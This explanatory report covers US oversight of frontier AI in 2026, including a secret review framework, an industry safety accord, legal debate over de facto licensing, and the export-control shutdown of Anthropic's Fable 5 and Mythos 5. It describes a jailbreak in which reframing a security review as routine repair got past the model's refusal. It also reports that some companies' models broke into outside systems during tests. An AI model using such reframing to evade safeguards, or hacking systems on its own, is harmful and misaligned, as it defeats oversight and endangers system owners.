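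It is harder to judge how freely OpenAI agreed. The Commerce Department had applied the export controls to Anthropic's models on 12 June, two weeks before the preview, and the Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have taken note. Axios' source said that OpenAI was already working with the administration before the controls were applied, so the cooperation cannot have begun out of fear of the same treatment, though that fear could have led the company to accept stricter terms than it had expected.

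Google took a similar step without a public dispute. On 21 July it announced that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework required by the order was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told the companies that the White House would not publish it. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework. When Axios asked about this, the official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

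Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. That description could cover more than cyber risks, although the order behind the framework covers only cyber. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage is more relevant to what the public will get, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems.

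The framework exempts open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. The exemption is strange if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, because developers cannot recall open weights. It makes more sense as a judgement about current abilities, since the best open models are weaker, and about which companies the US government can influence, since many of the leading open developers are Chinese. Officials seem to have had doubts too, since they told companies at the same briefing that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*.

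People who wanted stricter rules and people who wanted fewer both criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules were the wrong way to regulate such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules on advanced AI, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it, Fortune (2026) reported. Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies absent from the briefing might stay out of the reviews because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

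In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. As Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they argued in their letter that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. A company that has read the rules can plan its tests, security and launch dates around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess. Some smaller companies attended the August briefing, but officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. The disadvantage may be modest for now because many companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside the framework, but it would grow if one of them caught up.

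Little is publicly known about how officials have used the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The US government was among the first testers of GPT-6 Astra in September, but OpenAI may have arranged that without the framework, as it had with GPT-5.6. Because the threshold is also secret, the public cannot tell whether any particular model has been reviewed.

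### The accord and the task force

The White House then turned to a looser agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). By then several of the companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

The accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider check it too, and make a committee of independent board members responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. The first layer covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and companies should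 also ensure that their models do not break into systems on their own. The accord is broader than the June order in these respects, but it gives the government no part in release decisions.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord leaves open whether its measures will become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord does not replace the August framework, and it is not clear how the two fit together.

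On 4 October, after his administration had been restricting models for months, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Trump unveils AI task force*, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

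### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it can sell a product. American regulators already require this for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and the company usually has to prove that its product is safe. Critics of the administration argue that frontier AI now has such a system in practice, though no law establishes one.

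The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch. The paper calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complains that nobody knows how to qualify for a licence. It says the administration itself did not know what precautions would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, thought the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

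The Center for American Progress, on the left, reached much the same conclusion in August. It argued that officials now decide what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It also argued that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It worried most that a president could abuse this power, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or by holding up a company's release while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but because the criteria are secret, outsiders would have no way to tell a security decision from a political favour.

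The administration says companies take part voluntarily. Under Section 3(c) of the order, its frontier-model provisions cannot be read as a licensing requirement, and the order sets no penalty for declining a review. Axios' source on GPT-5.6 also denied that the government was suddenly intervening more forcefully, and said that models that capable simply needed adequate safeguards before release.

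The Center for American Progress regards the export controls of 12 June as a stark contradiction of section 3(c). Read literally, the two do not conflict, because the clause limits only what the order itself authorises and does not stop officials from using other laws. This also makes the clause less reassuring, since a developer that declines a voluntary review still has to consider what else the government might do.

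| | Ordinary licensing | GPT-5.6 in June 2026 | The August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer need permission to release? | Yes, by law | Not by law, but it waited for clearance | Officially no |
| Are the criteria public? | Usually | No | No |
| What is the penalty for going ahead without permission? | Set by law | None announced | None in the order |
| Can the developer appeal? | Usually | No known procedure | No known procedure |

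The company waited for permission to release GPT-5.6, which is the central feature of licensing, but it had none of the protections that licensing gives an applicant. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of that case. It is less certain that the term fits the whole system, because one clearance is little evidence of a general rule and nobody outside the process knows how officials have applied the framework since. Companies' lawyers were already taking the review seriously in June, when Skadden advised clients to consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules.

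Just Security's analysis argues instead that this arrangement benefits the leading companies more than it harms them. They helped design the framework, are likely to be among the "trusted partners", and can borrow the government's authority while smaller competitors struggle to get in. Around the time of the order, OpenAI told reporters that it wanted mandatory evaluations. This account explains why large developers responded so mildly to the order, but it fits the GPT-5.6 episode less well, since OpenAI complained publicly about losing control of its own customer list. Perhaps the leading companies want government review as long as they can predict its outcome.

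### The legal questions

The administration would need legal authority to make its reviews compulsory. The June order cites no particular statute, only the Constitution and US law in general. Just Security's analysis concludes that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in legislation. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reached a similar view before any of these events, even though it supports restricting dangerous models. It cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Deciding whether a company can sell a leading AI model would probably qualify.

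A government request to limit a release is much harder to challenge than an order. A developer that agrees has no order to take to court, and it may not want to antagonise officials who will review its next model. Section 5 of Executive Order 14409 also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Voluntary arrangements may therefore give officials more freedom than a licensing law, which would come with procedures and court review.

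The First Amendment raises a separate set of problems because it makes courts very suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops people from saying something before they have said it. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. The closest precedent dates from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court agreed that his software was speech, but the appeals court did not extend First Amendment protection to object code, the version that instructs a machine and that people do not normally read. The case does not bind other courts.

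Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people produce with the model, but not its weights. Even if the amendment does protect a release in some way, they expect courts to accept an approval system that gives developers proper procedural safeguards. A rule that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

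By this reasoning, the informal system of 2026 is in a weaker legal position than an openly compulsory one might be. A licensing law could define what developers were entitled to, set a deadline for decisions and allow appeals. The main argument for the informal system is speed. Mark and Scher themselves worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, and in June 2026 officials faced a model that was ready to launch within days. That is a good reason to act informally once or twice, but it is less convincing once the same officials have had months to write and publish a procedure.

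### A security label from a contract dispute

At least one national-security restriction on an AI company in 2026 came from a dispute over contract terms rather than fear of what a model could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own agreement to provide AI for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

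The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models more freely and complained that they had too many restrictions, although the label suggests a supplier whose products might endanger the military. When the White House objected to the wider release of Mythos in April, it was worried that there would be too few restrictions. Both disputes involved Anthropic and were framed in terms of national security, but the Pentagon dispute provides almost no evidence about how dangerous the company's models were.

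The Center for American Progress sees this history as a reason not to give the administration the benefit of the doubt when it cites security in restricting Anthropic's later models, though the Center accepts that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still had to limit GPT-5.6, which is evidence against the suspicion that officials were merely punishing a company they disliked. Hostility could have affected how harshly officials treated Anthropic, but it does not explain why they intervened in both cases.

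As of August 2026, the administration was still defending the designation in federal court. Until the courts settle this, AI companies cannot be sure how far the Pentagon may go in using such a designation against a supplier that refuses its terms.

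## The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The Pentagon's label was aimed at military use of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department went further on 12 June 2026, ordering the company to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched both off for every customer. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

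### From launch to shutdown

Officials already distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given them a list of 111 organisations it wanted to add to Project Glasswing, and they approved it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that Anthropic then told them that about 50 more had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The White House maintains that it threatened export controls over the matter, but in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that Anthropic had needed a threat.

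The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post's version makes Amazon look less responsible for what followed, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the paper.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber tasks. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model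 and approved it for launch, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including other developers'. Two sources familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), another person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was responding to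 a request for feedback. Both accounts come from people close to Amazon and make it seem less like an accuser. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met with other officials to decide what to do. They then demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with a group of officials that afternoon. He argued that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than a broad one, but did not persuade them.

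Sources disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. The accounts may differ partly because the two sides count different things as a warning, since officials could include the earlier dispute over Mythos. By every account, Anthropic had less than a day. Security experts thought a proper fix would take weeks, so when told to fix or withdraw the model, Anthropic could in practice only withdraw it.

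Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Export controls usually stop companies from sending things such as advanced chips to particular countries. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs.

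Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown identifies in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

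The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. Foreign persons include, for example, a British engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, but not US citizens or permanent residents. The rule therefore covered many of Anthropic's researchers, including some who might have repaired the safeguards.

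Anthropic concluded that it needed a worldwide shutdown, which Lutnick had not ordered, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that evening. Much of its traffic also came through other companies' software, where one business account could carry requests from staff in a dozen countries. Any foreign user it missed could have put the company in breach, so the only sure way to comply was to block everyone.

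Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answers could fit that definition if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

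The hardest part for the government is showing that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but finds it unconvincing because people can also work backwards from ordinary software to its source code, and the deemed-export rule still does not cover such software.

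The military-intelligence rule is also an awkward basis for a ban on all foreign users. Mayer Brown acknowledged that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order.

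Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. The order therefore removed a product with hundreds of millions of users after less formal review than an application to export a single item might receive.

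### Two accounts of the same report

Trump's adviser David Sacks made the government's case in a post on the Saturday, writing that a trusted partner had shown how to turn Fable 5 into something like a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Anonymous officials made further complaints, and Anthropic responded in a statement and through people close to it.

| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic |
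|---|---|---|
| Approval of the launch | The company failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June | The government knew the date and explicitly approved |
| Seriousness of the jailbreak | It unlocked dangerous cyber abilities | It exposed a few minor flaws that people already knew about |
| Response to the warning | The company refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company disputed the danger but did not refuse to resolve it |
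| Why other developers' models stayed online | None had reached the level of Mythos | Several could do the same things |
| Suspected Chinese access to Mythos | Part of the reason for the order | Officials did not raise it in the talks |

The complaint about the executive order is weak because the order's voluntary tests did not yet exist on 9 June. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in developing them.

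Whether the company refused is harder to settle, because both sides may be describing the same calls. Amodei thought he was clearing up a misunderstanding. Officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon could easily have taken an hour of argument as a refusal. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was "this is not a real issue".

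The suspicion about China comes from one unnamed person cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Concern about who was getting Mythos would help explain two odd features of the order. It banned foreigners, although Americans can use a jailbreak too, and it covered Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. But Anthropic had already cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, and if Chinese access was still a concern on 12 June, it is hard to see why nobody mentioned it.

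### What the Amazon report contained

Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, seems to have been the only outside expert to read the report in the first days. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes how the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. They then took several manual steps to produce scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris considered this routine defensive work and thought any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defenders.

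Moussouris is well qualified and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she had spent years negotiating to exempt defensive work from export controls, so she was likely to be sceptical of this control. The government's outside check supported the opposite conclusion. Officials showed Amazon's findings to the NSA, and a White House official told Cai and Haslett that they felt they had "proof", but did not say what it proved.

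Anthropic published a fuller account on 30 June. It had first mentioned only the discovery of minor, known flaws, but now acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had run the same tasks on weaker models, and many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All the models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

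If that is right, what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 added almost no risk. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help that night from GPT-5.5 or from Kimi, whose developer is outside the US Commerce Department's authority. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also said in The Irish Times that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things.

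The test is much weaker evidence about the marginal risk of Fable 5 as a whole, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to reveal whether the same technique would also unlock harder ones. Officials feared what else the safeguards might be blocking, and the potential harm was serious. Anthropic itself found that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, and that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 only because its classifiers worked. Leaving Fable 5 online for another week would have added a risk roughly equal to the chance that somebody fully broke the safeguards in that week, multiplied by the extra harm they could then do. The comparison with weaker models doesn't help estimate either the chance or the harm. The thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are better evidence, and they suggest that the chance was low.

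Anthropic was also judging its own product while the government was keeping it off the market. It published its conclusion without saying how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance each received. Those details could change the result, because the task is much easier when a model gets a hint about where to look. Moussouris's reading supports the claim that the tasks were ordinary, but she did not repeat the comparison.

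The obvious neutral judge was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This would be the best evidence in Anthropic's favour if CAISI had announced it, but the public account came from Anthropic. It also seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony to Congress. He said that the order was based on an evaluation of the models' risks and not on a phone call, and when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Both statements can be true, since very strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but nothing public shows that CAISI recommended the order.

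### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and had meetings planned with the Commerce Department, the CIA and the White House science adviser. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts believe no developer can build.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials knew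 who would be using it. Approving whole organisations also avoided having to check each user's nationality.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. By then Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique, but the classifier also affected people with harmless requests. Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would now go to Opus 4.8, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic did not update its launch figure for how often the safeguards triggered.

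The new classifier probably added little security. It passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own comparison. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user can get the same help. The classifier might still stop someone from building on Amazon's technique to do something worse. Anthropic later loosened the rule, and Fable 5.1 lets users look for flaws in source code.

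The other terms covered more than the jailbreak. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give designated officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and a share of its computing power. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is.

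### Error, precaution or leverage

On the evening of 12 June, officials had some good reasons for alarm. A major investor in Anthropic had brought them a finding that it had no obvious motive to exaggerate, and several other companies had also called. Anthropic had spent two months telling governments how dangerous this class of model was. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had written the legal case against itself by describing its product as a munition. Officials could also reverse the removal of a hosted model, unlike the damage from an attack.

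That argument justifies a short pause better than an 18-day one. Anthropic said publicly that same night that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had shown, and government testers could probably have checked this over the weekend. Nobody has said that they found it false. If the claim was true, officials had learned that the jailbreak was minor, and each further day kept defenders from their best tool for little gain.

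A rule about foreigners looks like the wrong instrument under almost any reading, because it does not fix a jailbreak. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser attributes the choice to a lack of alternatives, since the government had no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies for them. Officials seem to have felt constrained too, as one at the White House told Axios that "our hands were tied".

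There is little evidence that the order was part of a plan to punish Anthropic. Officials had approved the launch or at least let it happen, they asked for a voluntary withdrawal before using the law, and they soon signaled that they wanted a settlement. Some suspected that the order continued the company's feud with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating the order, though Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Personal irritation probably affected how hard officials pushed. One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude from Anthropic might be enough.

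The government's leverage is clearer in how the dispute ended. Officials imposed the controls in response to one narrow jailbreak and lifted them in return for promises about models that Anthropic had not yet built. On the first weekend, a person familiar with the episode had predicted that companies "will not screw with the White House". In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

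## How investors, banks and infrastructure operators respond

When the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 off the market in June, investors and customers learned that they could lose a finished product in an afternoon, for reasons officials did not publish. Fear of powerful models had already begun to influence where money went, sometimes for unexpected reasons.

### How fear reaches money

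Delaying a model's release costs its developer sales, while most of its expenses continue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, losing 1% of sales during a six-week delay like the one it announced in November would cost Anthropic roughly $77 million. The actual loss could be much higher or lower, because customers can keep using older models but may also move to a rival's newer one. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Holding back a model doesn't reduce these obligations.

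Safeguards can also drive customers away. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, after growing by about 144% in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists customers' problems with Fable's data-retention rules among the reasons for the slowdown. It also lists unpopular versions of Claude Opus, the quality of OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown the retention rules caused. The effect of the June shutdown is hard to see in the figures. The shutdown came in the second quarter, when growth was fastest, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so there was little revenue to lose.

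An AI developer's legal exposure is hard for investors to price. The developer might have to compensate the victims of an attack, and nervous customers might ask for stronger contractual protections. Fear of attacks could still help companies that sell security, because hospitals and banks should spend more on it if they expect more attacks.

### Why security companies' shares fell

Shares in security companies fell in February, after Anthropic launched an experimental tool that finds flaws in code and suggests fixes (B2B News, *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears*, 2026). They fell again on 27 March, the day after news of the Mythos leak (ShareCompare, 2026), and on 9 April, two days after Anthropic officially announced Mythos (CRN, *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*).

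| Date in 2026 | Recent news | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler | Tenable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic's tool for defenders | Nearly −10% | −3% | Nearly −10% | −12% |
| 27 March, during trading | Mythos leak | −5.4% | −5.5% | −5.6% | −8.3% |
| 9 April | Mythos announcement | −7.5% | −3.9% | −11.4% | Not reported |

The February fall suggests that share prices fell in March and April because investors worried that AI companies would take business from security vendors, rather than because they feared cyberattacks. In February, investors sold the same companies, in most cases more heavily, on news of a product that helps defenders. Digital Today attributes the March fall to concern about lost business. Tenable, which mainly sells tools for finding weaknesses in customers' systems, fell the furthest of the four in both February and March, which fits this explanation.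 *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that the investment bank Stephens thought a model like Mythos might increase threats and would not reduce the need for security. On that view, investors who feared attacks had a reason to buy shares in security companies.

Fear of attacks may still have played a part, since a strong enough attacker could make existing security products look inadequate. Analysts disagreed about what the March news was. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) links the fall to Claude Code Security, a tool for writing safer software. The bank Berenberg thought Claude already had that tool and expected only incremental advances from the new model. April's falls are also hard to interpret. Many leading security companies were working with Anthropic on Project Glasswing, which might have reassured their shareholders, and analysts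 gave Zscaler mixed assessments that week.

### What event studies add

A fall in one day's share price is weak evidence about any single cause, because the whole market may have fallen or other news may have come out. Finance researchers try to deal with this through event studies. They use an earlier period to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and then calculate the abnormal return on the day of the news:

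*abnormal return* = *R* − (*α* + *βR*<sub>m</sub>)

Here *R* is the share's return, *R*<sub>m</sub> is the market's return, and *α* and *β* come from the earlier period. Suppose a share with an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2 falls by 5.5% on a day when the market falls by 2%. The market accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the fall, which leaves an abnormal return of −3.1%. Attributing the whole fall to the news would overstate its effect by more than three quarters.

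*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that an event study needs publicly traded companies and a short period with no other important news. Even then, it measures the cost investors expect, not the cost that follows. Anthropic had not listed its shares in June, nor had OpenAI in September when it gave Astra a Critical rating, so neither company's own shares can be studied this way for those events.

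The second condition is hard to meet when AI news comes every few days. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines eight companies that maintain the older computer systems many banks depend on. Their cumulative abnormal return was about −6.4% over three days around 24 February. That period overlaps with the sell-off in security shares. Trading in the study's comparison companies also rose almost as much as trading in the eight vendors, so technology investors in general were unsettled that week.

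*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by leading developers. Shares that tend to rise with AI use did better around these releases than shares that do not. Investors therefore seem to treat a new frontier model as good news for businesses that benefit from AI. The study groups releases by developer, not by perceived danger, so it cannot show whether investors react differently to models that people fear. Its data end in April 2026, before the government had restricted any release.

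### How investors valued Anthropic

The nearest thing to a market price for Anthropic in June was a contract that let traders bet on its value before it listed. Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* reports that the contract fell by 3.7% after the order. Only about $8.6 million was at stake in open contracts, compared with the company's $965 billion valuation, so a few traders could have moved the price. The fall could also mean either that traders were confident of a small loss or that they saw a small chance of a disastrous one.

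Far more money was involved by November, when Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in any such offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and the company sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed just above $97, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

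Investors clearly thought Anthropic was still worth buying at $83 despite government restrictions. They may still have thought the risk was significant, since a buyer could have expected both another shutdown and enough growth to more than make up for it. Some may even have taken the government's alarm as a sign of how good the product was.

### What Anthropic told them

Anthropic had warned these buyers in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible shareholders. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these risks include "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" by people who misuse Anthropic's models, and that the company thought misuse in biology could do even greater harm.

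Anthropic cited the June shutdown and warned that similar government restrictions could happen again. It said such measures could damage its reputation whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that customers might delay or cancel purchases because of its dispute with the Pentagon. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in that dispute in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the "supply chain risk" designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

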